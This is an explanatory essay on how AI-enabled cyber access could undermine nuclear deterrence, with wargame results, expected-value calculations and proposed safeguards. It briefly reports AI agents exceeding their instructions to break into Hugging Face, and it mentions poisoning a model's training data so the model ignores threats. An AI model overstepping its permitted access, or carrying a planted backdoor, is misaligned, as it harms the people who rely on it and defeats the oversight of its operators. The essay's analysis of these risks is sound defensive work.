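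An intruder would have trouble proving that it had access to a rival's missiles, so holding that access in reserve might not give it the same power as attacking them, even if it seems easier. If the intruder briefly shut down one missile as a demonstration, the owner would know that something was wrong and where to look. If the same flaw affected the whole force, that one demonstration could expose the intruder's access to all of it. Without proof, the rival could not tell the intruder's claim from a bluff.

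Secret access gives no bargaining power, but it may make the intruder bolder. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised it, so both sides would expect to win.

The access might also disappear. If, hypothetically, updates, inspections and new equipment gave a 20 percent chance each year of closing it, only about a third of such footholds would last five years. Without checking, an intruder might threaten a rival with access that no longer existed, but checking too often would risk discovery.

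Coercion would work better if the owner could not remove the flaw quickly. The threat is most serious when the flaw is in a component that every missile contains, because replacing it might take years, and the owner would know about the flaw but remain vulnerable during that time. Even then, the owner could rely on its submarines and bombers or find another way to send orders, so the intruder would need to compromise those as well.

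### Could cyber weapons deter on their own?

A country that relied on cyber weapons alone would have to deter its enemies by threatening damage less certain than that of a nuclear explosion. A warhead that reaches a city will destroy it whatever software the city uses, while a cyberattack depends on details of the target that can change overnight. A disabled power grid is also much easier to repair than a destroyed city. But the difference is partly one of degree, because a great many people would die if AI could shut down a country's electricity, water and food distribution together for months.

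Nuclear weapons are also easier for an enemy to see. Governments display their missiles, and satellites can count silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A rival could therefore underestimate a cyber arsenal and attack. The arsenal would then have failed as a deterrent, even if it worked perfectly afterwards.

The owner could try to correct this with a demonstration. A nuclear test far from any enemy shows what the weapon can do without making it less effective, because knowing about an explosion does not protect anyone from it. But using a cyber weapon shows the victim which weakness to repair. Because such weaknesses can be repaired, cyber weapons are also less durable. A warhead can last for decades with maintenance, but a routine update can make malware useless, possibly without its owner finding out.

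An AI lead would help with both problems. A state could demonstrate that its AI finds new flaws quickly, perhaps on a test network like the ones AISI built, without revealing any flaw in a particular enemy's systems. Repairing one weakness would not end the threat, because the state could keep finding new ways to break in. This would be a better deterrent than a secret collection of malware, though the enemy would still have to guess how well the test results applied to its own equipment.

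The cyber deterrent also has to survive an attack. Delaney describes AI data centres as centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage the power grid and electronics over a wide area, including data centres, so a nuclear-armed enemy might destroy much of the deterrent in a first strike. The owner could hide copies of its AI in many places or plant malware in advance. But the hidden copies would still need computers and electricity, and planted malware has the same weaknesses as any other secret access.

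Non-nuclear pressure on nuclear-armed states has a poor record. Winter-Levy describes the results of sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations as "extremely mixed" at best. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic strength of North Korea, yet they have had little success in making it change course on matters it cares about. This evidence is less discouraging for a state that only wants to avoid being attacked, because deterring an enemy is usually easier than making it give something up.

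Software superiority would matter more in conflicts where nuclear threats are not believable. As Goldstein and Salib point out, American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over that war. A country that fell behind in AI might lose many such conflicts and still be able to defend its own territory. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the country ahead in AI could go further by making a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. That strategy is dangerous because nobody can predict which demand would provoke a frightened or humiliated leader into starting one.

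## What does the possibility of software capture do to nuclear deterrence?

States display their nuclear arsenals to deter attack, but they have to hide any access to a rival's command software. A secret breach can therefore leave two governments in a crisis with incompatible ideas of who would win a war. A government that knows of or suspects a breach in its own command system may loosen its safeguards because it doubts the system will work.

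### Showing missiles and hiding malware

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) points out that nuclear weapons, unlike most military power, lose very little value when an enemy learns about them and can prepare, because defences can't stop every missile and one that gets through may destroy a capital. Although the Soviet Union was secretive, it drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites watch its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped to keep the peace, because each superpower could estimate what it would lose in a war.

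An intruder, by contrast, loses its access by revealing it, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers fixed the security flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay compare the problem to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not warn the United States of the attack because the Americans could not credibly promise to leave their fleet where it was.

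The argument draws on a theory of why wars happen. Fighting destroys lives and wastes money, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could usually settle on similar terms without fighting. They are more likely to fight when they disagree about the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two nuclear-armed states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One has secretly disabled the other's missiles. It expects a 90 percent chance of winning a war and losses of 10 from fighting it, so war is worth 80 to it (0.9 × 100 − 10), and it will refuse any settlement worth less. The other state believes its missiles work, so it expects its rival to back down and offers nothing. A settlement was possible, because the victim would rather give up the whole territory than suffer a nuclear attack. But it would offer the territory only if it knew about the breach, and then it could repair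 the breach and go back to offering nothing.

This requires an intruder to be confident in an attack it has never tested on the real missiles. That confidence could be misplaced, and Lindsay includes overconfidence about a cyberattack among the ways a nuclear war could start. An overconfident intruder would attack believing it was safe from retaliation, and the missiles would then launch.

Allies could also misjudge the situation. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that a country under another's nuclear protection might take risks it would avoid if it knew the protection had failed. If the protector held the secret advantage, its allies would see it behaving recklessly without knowing why, and might start making their own security arrangements.

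### What if the owner finds the breach?

Gartzke and Lindsay work out how a breach would probably affect a crisis, depending on whether it is real or imagined and whether the owner can repair it.

| What the owner of the arsenal knows | If there is no breach | If there is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | Greatest risk of war |
| Detects a breach it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the owner may fire for fear of losing its weapons | The rival can briefly coerce the owner, or the owner may fire for fear of losing its weapons |
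| Detects a breach and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

An owner can mistakenly believe its arsenal has been breached, either because of a false alarm or because a rival has planted misleading evidence to make it paranoid. Even after a successful repair, a problem remains, because the owner now knows, or believes, that its rival was trying to disable its arsenal.

Earlier writers mostly worried that an owner would discover an intrusion and fire before its weapons stopped working. Gartzke and Lindsay think an undetected breach is more dangerous, because an owner unaware of it has no reason to be careful. An owner that knows it is in a weak position might compromise, though it could go back on any concessions after fixing its system.

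They expect the greatest danger when a strong state faces a weak one, and their main example is the United States and North Korea. The stronger state wants secret access as insurance in case deterrence fails, but that access makes failure more likely. They wrote in 2016, a year before North Korea's long-range missile tests, that the country had no meaningful way to deliver its dozen or so bombs. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens a pre-emptive nuclear war if the country's leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

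In 2019 Lindsay catalogued 21 ways cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation. Most require someone to panic, misread the evidence or make a mistake. Only the cyber commitment problem could lead clear-thinking leaders to war without any further assumptions, so he ranks it as the most dangerous. He accepts that people may doubt it is plausible, because a hardened command system would be so difficult to disable, and he stresses that every scenario on his list is very unlikely.

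### A wargame with 580 players

Nobody has a set of real cyberattacks on nuclear command systems to study, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). It had 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. About 71 percent were American, and 16 percent had some nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country, Our State, which had the same nuclear and conventional forces as its neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and hints at using nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams chose their responses from a list of sixteen actions and explained their plans in writing. They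 had no live opponent, and nobody told them how their plans turned out, so the researchers could compare teams that faced identical situations.

The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably cut off its ability to launch for an unknown length of time. Others learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their system and that it was unclear how to close it. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

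| Starting position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them held an exploit. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, that is about nine teams, and the probability of all nine holding an exploit by chance is less than 1 percent. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams, so it may be due to chance.

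Some teams also combined exploits with other kinds of attack on Other State's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to disable those forces. Twenty planned to use cyberattack alone, nineteen planned to combine it with other operations such as air strikes, and four planned to use no cyberattack. One team intended to knock out the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost land and force a surrender. Plans like this could start a nuclear war even though the team never chose to use a nuclear weapon, because some of Other State's weapons might survive and still work.

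Teams that feared a breach behaved more cautiously. In the second scenario, teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Among players on those teams, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second believed the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some did not trust their own weapons to work, and one player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

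Many teams nevertheless tried to protect themselves by giving lower commanders the authority to launch, or by automating the launch, though Schneider and colleagues do not say how many. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. A commander with those orders might mistake a hardware fault, like the one that cut off fifty American missiles in 2010, for an attack on the command system.

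Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. Using the exploit is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers had told the players it would probably work. They deliberately made it unrealistically powerful so that if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one presumably wouldn't either. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence, because in the second scenario a little over 30 percent of them still included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in their plans, with no information suggesting that they could carry it out.

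Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a state that enters a crisis relying on weapons that have secretly stopped working. The game did not test this case, because every vulnerable team knew it was vulnerable. With no opponent to strike back, aggressive plans may also have looked safer than they would in a real crisis.

### Why fear leads to precautions before it leads to war

A simple calculation with illustrative values helps explain why the vulnerable teams loosened control of their weapons but did not fire them. Let peace be worth 0 to a government, being disarmed −80, and nuclear war −100. A precaution such as pre-delegation or a higher state of alert lowers the government's payoff by 10 and, for now, eliminates the risk of being disarmed. The government assigns a probability p to its rival disarming it.

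| Choice | Expected value | If p = 5% | If p = 20% | If p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −80p | −4 | −16 | −80 |
| Take the precaution | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Start a nuclear war | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The precaution is the better choice when 80p exceeds 10, or when p is above 12.5 percent. Starting a war is never the better choice, even if the government is certain that its rival will disarm it. Fear of capture therefore leads governments to handle nuclear weapons in riskier ways long before it leads them to attack deliberately.

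This is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the expected loss from the precaution may come from the risk of an accident. With these values, a 10 percent chance of an unintended nuclear war also has an expected loss of 10. A government could therefore reasonably accept that chance to avoid a 12.5 percent chance of being disarmed, which would make war more likely even though nobody wanted one.

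The threshold rises if the precaution is less effective. If it removes only half the risk, the government should take it only once p passes 25 percent. The conclusion about starting a war assumes that disarmament is less bad than nuclear war. A dictator may disagree if he expects that disarmament would lead to his country being invaded and himself being killed. If he values disarmament at −120, starting a war beats doing nothing once p passes 83 percent. An effective precaution is still much better than either, so he would be most tempted to attack if he had no such precaution left. A state with few weapons and a fragile command system could reach that point sooner than a large nuclear power.

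The calculation also leaves out the rival's reaction. The rival sees the alert but cannot be sure of the reason for it, so it may conclude that an attack is coming and put its own forces on alert. That would seem to confirm the first government's fears, and two states that both started below the threshold could push each other over it.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share a network

The vulnerable teams in the wargame knew that Other State had targeted their nuclear command. In a real war, a state might damage its enemy's nuclear command without meaning to, because the same satellites, radars and communication links often also serve conventional forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes the nuclear use that might follow as inadvertent escalation, in which a government deliberately chooses to fight a conventional war that then leads to a nuclear war it did not plan.

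James Acton, a nuclear security specialist quoted in the article, thinks both sides in a war between the United States and either China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack such shared systems. An army can fight more effectively if it disables its enemy's radars or communication links. Weeks of such attacks could badly damage one or both countries' nuclear command systems. Analysts have mostly treated this as a danger of American attacks, but Acton warns that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could have the same effect.

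A government that loses part of a shared network may take the attack for the opening of a nuclear strike, or worry that its weapons will soon be unusable. Lindsay adds that it may fear losing its chance to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear forces before they fire. These fears can arise even if the attacker wanted only to ground some aircraft and did not know that nuclear orders used the same link.

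Weapons can cause the same confusion as networks. Caitlin Talmadge, whom the article also cites, points to missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attack meant to destroy conventional missiles, or the software that runs them, could also remove part of the enemy's nuclear force.

According to the article, attacks that corrupt information carry the greatest risk of escalation because they exploit people's trust in their data. An officer whose screen goes dead knows to look elsewhere, but a false reading gives no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker who planted false data in a conventional air defence network might not know that a nuclear warning centre used the same feed.

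Sharing a network could also protect it, because an attacker who knows that a link carries nuclear orders has a good reason to leave it alone. But attackers may not know this, since states have obvious reasons to keep the layout of their nuclear networks secret.

### Spying looks like preparing an attack

A government that discovers an intrusion in its nuclear command system cannot easily tell what the intruder intends, so it is likely to assume the worst. Lindsay, drawing on work by Ben Buchanan, calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. An intruder must break into the network whether it wants to read messages or block them, and the methods are largely the same. A program that only copies files may later download something destructive. Stuxnet, for example, carried out reconnaissance before it started to damage centrifuges.

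The intruder may even have peaceful intentions. In one of Lindsay's examples, a state breaks into a rival's system to check that the rival's deterrent works. Knowing that it does would usually make the intruder more cautious in a crisis. But if the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot know the motive and has little reason to believe an explanation.

Suppose the government in the earlier calculation normally estimates its risk of being disarmed at 5 percent, well below the threshold for taking a precaution. It then finds an intruder in its command network. If it believes that one in five intrusions is preparation for a successful disarming attack and the rest are espionage, its estimate rises to 20 percent. It now takes the precaution, although there is an 80 percent chance that the intruder was only spying.

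An intrusion is more dangerous if a government discovers it during a crisis. In peacetime, the government can investigate, repair the system and complain, although it will trust its rival less in the next crisis. During a crisis, it might have only hours to respond, and removing the intruder could interrupt its own communications when it most needs them.

AI agents that exceed their instructions would complicate this further. If an agent broke into a foreign military network the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the accused government might honestly deny ordering the intrusion. The victim would have no particular reason to believe the denial, because a government that had ordered it would deny it too.

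### Could uncertainty make leaders more careful?

Cyber operations have so far caused little escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, of cyberattacks during conventional wars, and of wargames and surveys, none of which found that cyber operations made crises more violent. Scholars have suggested several reasons: victims can often undo the damage, cyberattacks anger people less than bombs do, and attackers may hesitate to damage networks they also use. However, most of this evidence concerns targets far less sensitive than nuclear command, so it may not apply to an attack on the systems a state relies on to survive.

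The same doubt that might make a leader fire early could instead make a leader more willing to compromise. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this of some states that discover a breach, and the vulnerable teams in the wargame lend this some support. Even a government that has found no breach may be more careful if it suspects its deterrent is incomplete. But Gartzke and Lindsay expect states to underestimate their vulnerability, so the suspicion may be weaker than it should be.

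Doubt can restrain the attacker too. In the wargame, some teams that held an exploit did not use it, often because they feared nuclear retaliation or wanted to save it for later. One team left Other State's command system working "to avoid unintended effects". A government that wants its enemy to stop fighting has a particular reason to leave that system working, because a leader cut off from the armed forces cannot order them to stop.

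Mutual vulnerability restrained teams somewhat in the first scenario, when the stakes were lower. Of the teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves, 45 percent used it, and teams that were also vulnerable used theirs about half as often. In the second scenario, the vulnerable teams used their exploit slightly more often than the others who had one. Several said they needed to strike first because their own system was exposed. If real leaders behaved this way, mutual vulnerability would restrain them in minor crises but not in those most likely to become nuclear.

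Better warning is a more dependable source of caution because it gives leaders a reason to wait, however they feel about risk. Lindsay expects more sensors and better analysis to help separate real attacks from false alarms, and more robust networks to keep surviving commanders in touch with their forces. In the earlier calculation, a leader who could reliably rule out a disarming attack would not need the precaution. Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to some errors of judgement. But leaders will trust a better warning system more, so an intruder who captured it could do more harm.

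### Stopping a rival before it gets ahead

A government may also fear a future breach. If it believes a rival is close to software dominance, it can wait and hope its arsenal survives, or try to stop the rival's AI programme first. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the temptation to act first requires only a belief that advanced AI would be decisive. The temptation grows if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use the AI to dominate others, and such a promise would be hard to believe when nobody outside can inspect the software.

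States have sometimes started wars to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. However, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if one country's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

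Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed turning this temptation into a form of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deliberately recalling mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying the equipment. No power would make such a bid if it expected this response.

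The proposal assumes that a lead in superintelligence would keep growing. Wildeford's summary of this premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that the first country to develop superintelligence could use its advantage to build still more powerful AI and to improve its cyberattacks and defences. Waiting would then be dangerous, because a rival that fell behind might never catch up.

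Some critics doubt the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation commented on the proposal in 2025 in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China can carry out the necessary strikes on the other without using nuclear weapons.

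Secret sabotage would avoid open war, but the cyber commitment problem makes it hard to threaten convincingly. Missiles aimed at data centres would be a more visible threat, but using them would start a war between nuclear powers. Mutual assured destruction avoids part of this difficulty because a state has to carry out its threat only after it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike a project that had not yet hurt anyone.

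In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to organise those threats into a stable system than to pretend they do not exist. This is a reasonable answer to people who think that discussing sabotage encourages it, but it does not show that sabotage would work or that the victim would not retaliate.

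Suppose a frightened government sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will gain software dominance and disarm it. Under the values from the earlier calculation, its expected loss is 40. Sabotage would halve the chance of being disarmed but might start a nuclear war. The government breaks even if the risk of war is 25 percent, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 80 = 40. So a government that would never choose to start a nuclear war might still accept almost a one in four chance of causing one.

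This calculation depends on the estimate of the rival's progress, and MAIM works only if that estimate is fairly accurate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph will not show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or serving chatbots. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may attack a harmless project, while one that underestimates it may issue no threat until the rival can already disable its missiles.

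## Which safeguards would keep a software breach from becoming control of weapons?

A government that distrusts its own launch software can arrange its arsenal so that a breach does little harm, which is safer than sabotaging a rival's data centres. Control of the software gives control of the weapons only if a program can operate them, an intruder can reach and change that program, no independent gate stands in the way, and the owner cannot take control back in time. A safeguard against seizure has to make at least one of these conditions false. It should also preserve positive control, the owner's ability to fire, because losing that ability would have the same effect as an intruder disabling the arsenal.

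| Safeguard | Condition it works against | Cost to positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Giving no program the power to fire | A program can operate the weapons | Retaliation needs surviving people |
| Locks that need something no program holds | No independent gate | Keyholders must be alive and reachable |
| Isolated networks | An intruder can reach the program | Slower repairs and fewer routes for orders |
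| Diverse components | No independent gate | More equipment to maintain and learn |
| Manual fallback | The owner cannot recover in time | Slower, and useless without practice |
| Independent checks on warnings | None of the four, but they hinder deception | Minutes of the time for a decision |
| Supply-chain inspection | An intruder can reach the program | Delays to spare parts |
| Formal verification | An intruder can change what the program does | Each update needs a new proof |

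### Locks that need people

The simplest safeguard is to give no program the power to launch weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against any use of AI in automated retaliation. Shanahan thinks a ban on automated launch authority would be relatively easy to write, because people understand the danger. He would still use AI for warhead design and weapon safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also predicts gains from predictive maintenance, which finds parts that are about to fail. Keeping AI out of nuclear forces altogether would therefore give up some reliability.

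Programs carry and check launch orders even when they have no power to fire weapons, so the owner needs safeguards that still work when those programs are compromised. The stronglink in an American warhead is a good model because the weapon does not store the pattern that represents human intent. But this protection lasts only as long as the pattern also stays out of other computers. If people enter codes through equipment that an intruder controls, the codes are no longer independent of the software.

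An owner can also divide a code among several people. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the code is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder receives a different point on the line. A keyholder with one point learns nothing about the code, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Any two keyholders can combine their points to draw the line and find the code. The owner can require three or more keyholders by using a curve instead of a line.

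Suppose each keyholder has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in a crisis and a 5 percent chance of giving up their share to an intruder. These figures are invented, and no state is known to use such a scheme.

| Arrangement | Owner can use the code | Intruder can use the code |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 90% | 5% |
| Two keyholders, both needed | 81% | 0.25% |
| Three keyholders, any two needed | 97% | 0.7% |
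| Five keyholders, any three needed | 99% | 0.1% |

Requiring two people to act together gives up some positive control to gain negative control. Adding spare keyholders can improve both, so the conflict between "always" and "never" depends partly on design. But the gain depends on the keyholders being independent. If all five work in the same building, one missile could kill them all, and if they keep their shares on the same model of device, one flaw could expose every share. If all five believed the same false warning, they would also open the lock together.

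### How far can the owner isolate the system?

An arsenal's owner can use one-way links to control the direction in which data moves. Such a link has a light source at one end of a cable and a detector at the other, so data can't travel backwards, whatever the software on either side does. A launch site could send out reports on its condition through the link without giving anyone a way in. Orders and warnings have to travel inward, though, and a one-way link offers no protection against a false message moving in the permitted direction.

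Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes "firebreaks" that would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approved it. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would physically disconnect AI used for early warning from launch authority. A captured warning program then could not launch weapons by itself, but the President could still order a launch in response to a false warning. Kimball would also forbid AI to select nuclear targets, including during a war. Planners would then prepare new options more slowly in wartime, when they might have lost many of their staff.

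Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that integrating nuclear command is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services. Shared networks could give a launch order more routes to the forces, but they also give an intruder more points of entry. Kimball warns that misconfigured software meant for conventional forces might contribute to an accidental nuclear launch.

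### Different parts, and people who can manage without them

A nuclear state could have three teams each write a program to check launch messages, run the programs on different processors, and accept a message only if at least two programs approved it. An intruder who captured one program would be outvoted by the other two. The device that counts the votes would still be a single point of failure, and the teams might make the same mistakes.

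Suppose that two programs each wrongly accept one forged message in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both accept the same forgery once in a million attempts. If 5 percent of the errors are common to both, this happens about once in 20,000 attempts. Programmers who studied the same textbooks will share some errors, and so will teams that use the same AI to write code. Identical spare parts protect well against ordinary breakdowns, but they are even less effective against an intruder than programs that share only some errors.

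A manual fallback makes it harder for an intruder to keep control. Officers who can pass orders by voice and check them against paper codes can disconnect a captured system and still command their forces. Ideally, this strengthens both negative and positive control. But the crews need regular practice, and they must notice the breach before anything is launched. Shanahan wants people ready to step in as soon as an AI system behaves unexpectedly, which is only possible if somebody nearby can still do the job without it.

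The manual fallback also needs its own safeguards. If it requires fewer checks than the normal procedure, an intruder might disable the main system to make crews use the fallback.

### Checking whether the attack is real

Protection against deception depends on the warning system. According to Agahi, AI could help by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and by looking for unusual patterns in the readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

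The value of such a check depends on where its data come from. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but on one peaceful day in 1,000 it reports a false one. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 percent. If a second check confirms the attack, and that check is wrong once in 100 times for reasons unrelated to the first system's errors, the chance rises to about 91 percent. But if the second check reads the same corrupted feed and therefore always agrees with the first, a leader who hears both report an attack still faces only a 9 percent chance that it is real.

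A new type of missile may not match a library of known signatures, and an intruder who obtained a copy of the library would know what a convincing false launch looks like. Agahi adds that a program may correctly detect a launch without understanding the political situation that would show whether it is a threat. Agahi also warns against trusting AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Staff in that war had far more time to check a target than a President would have for a missile warning.

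### Inspecting parts and proving programs

Supply-chain inspectors try to find tampering before equipment enters service. For software, two separate teams can build the program from the same source code and compare the results. For hardware, inspectors can take a random sample and examine it closely, often destroying it.

Inspecting a sample of parts is more likely to expose an attempt to disable a whole missile force than an attempt to seize control of a few missiles. Suppose 400 missiles contain the same part and inspectors examine 40 of those parts. An attacker who wanted to disable the whole force would have to tamper with nearly all the parts, so inspectors would probably find the tampering by examining even one, if they knew what to look for. An attacker who needed only a few missiles might alter four parts, and the inspectors would then have a 34 percent chance of choosing at least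 one of them.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Testing can rarely do this, because even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Engineers might prove that a unit never sends a launch signal without two valid codes. They might also prove that it always sends one when the codes are valid, so formal verification is one of the few safeguards that can directly strengthen positive control.

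A proof that a program is correct depends on its specification and assumptions being right. It usually assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, and it does not protect against an unauthorised person who has a valid code. The method suits small programs with a precise job. No one can write a precise specification for recognising a real attack, so engineers cannot prove that a warning model does so correctly.

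AI models are similarly hard to inspect. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that someone could poison a model's training data to make it ignore particular threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. Researchers are developing methods to work out how trained models function internally, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. A proof is therefore best applied to the small gate between an AI system and anything that can act on its output.

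### What does a human in the loop need?

Most governments describe their main safeguard as a "human in the loop", a rule that a person must take the decisive step before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Kimball (2026) objects in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that states have not agreed what the phrase means or how to hold anyone to it. An officer who presses a button whenever a screen recommends it technically satisfies the rule. To prevent a mistaken launch, the officer needs time to check the recommendation, information that does not come from the possibly breached program, and real power to refuse.

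A person who lacks time, independent evidence or the ability to refuse adds little protection. Suppose that during mistaken warnings an officer has enough time in 90 percent of cases and is able to refuse in 90 percent, but has independent evidence in only 10 percent. If these three conditions are unrelated, the officer will stop about 8 percent of the mistaken launches. Always having enough time would raise this only to 9 percent.

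How long leaders have to assess a warning depends mostly on policy. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. A President would then have longer to investigate, but might lose the silo missiles if the warning was real.

Independent information is harder to arrange, because leaders may not know which assessments an AI has influenced. Shanahan would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in ordinary military systems could affect nuclear decisions, including tests by teams that try to make the system fail. With disclosure, a President would know which assessments to treat with suspicion, but would still need a second opinion from someone who has seen other evidence, preferably before reading the AI's summary.

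An officer's power to refuse a launch depends partly on what happens if the officer does nothing. Hesitating is safe if the weapons stay locked until someone acts, but if the program proceeds unless someone stops it, a launch can happen just because the officer is distracted, frightened or cut off. Officers must also be able to refuse without expecting punishment, even when doing the right thing means breaking procedure, as it did for Petrov in 1983.

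But officers who can reject a false order can also reject a real one, which weakens positive control. A government could limit this problem by letting officers demand confirmation through another channel without giving each of them a permanent veto. The delay from seeking confirmation would matter most to a government that plans to launch on warning.

An owner could test the human reviewers by secretly adding false readings to exercises and counting how many they catch. Otherwise, reviewers who have approved thousands of correct recommendations may never find out how they would respond to a wrong one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody has clearly defined which decisions people must make.

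### What have governments promised?

In a 2022 paper to the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States said they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. An early draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the published version left out nuclear weapons.

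In the defence law it passed in 2024, Congress stated that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear decisions, as Kimball quotes it. The word "positive" appears to rule out a system that treats silence as consent. But the quoted principle covers only the execution of a decision, not the advice behind it, and Congress can change the policy later.

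The United States and China made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents did not mention warning, planning or the transmission of orders. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's agreement a "valuable first step". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), published four days before the commitment, said that international efforts did not adequately address AI systems that support decisions.

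Russia has moved a little closer to the other long-established nuclear powers. In a May 2026 report for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it described the decisive role of human judgement in nuclear matters as "an immutable constant". This describes Russian practice more than it makes a promise. India told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

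### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

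Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly's First Committee, which includes every member state, approved it by 115 votes to 8 on 6 November 2025, and the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9 on 1 December, both times with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

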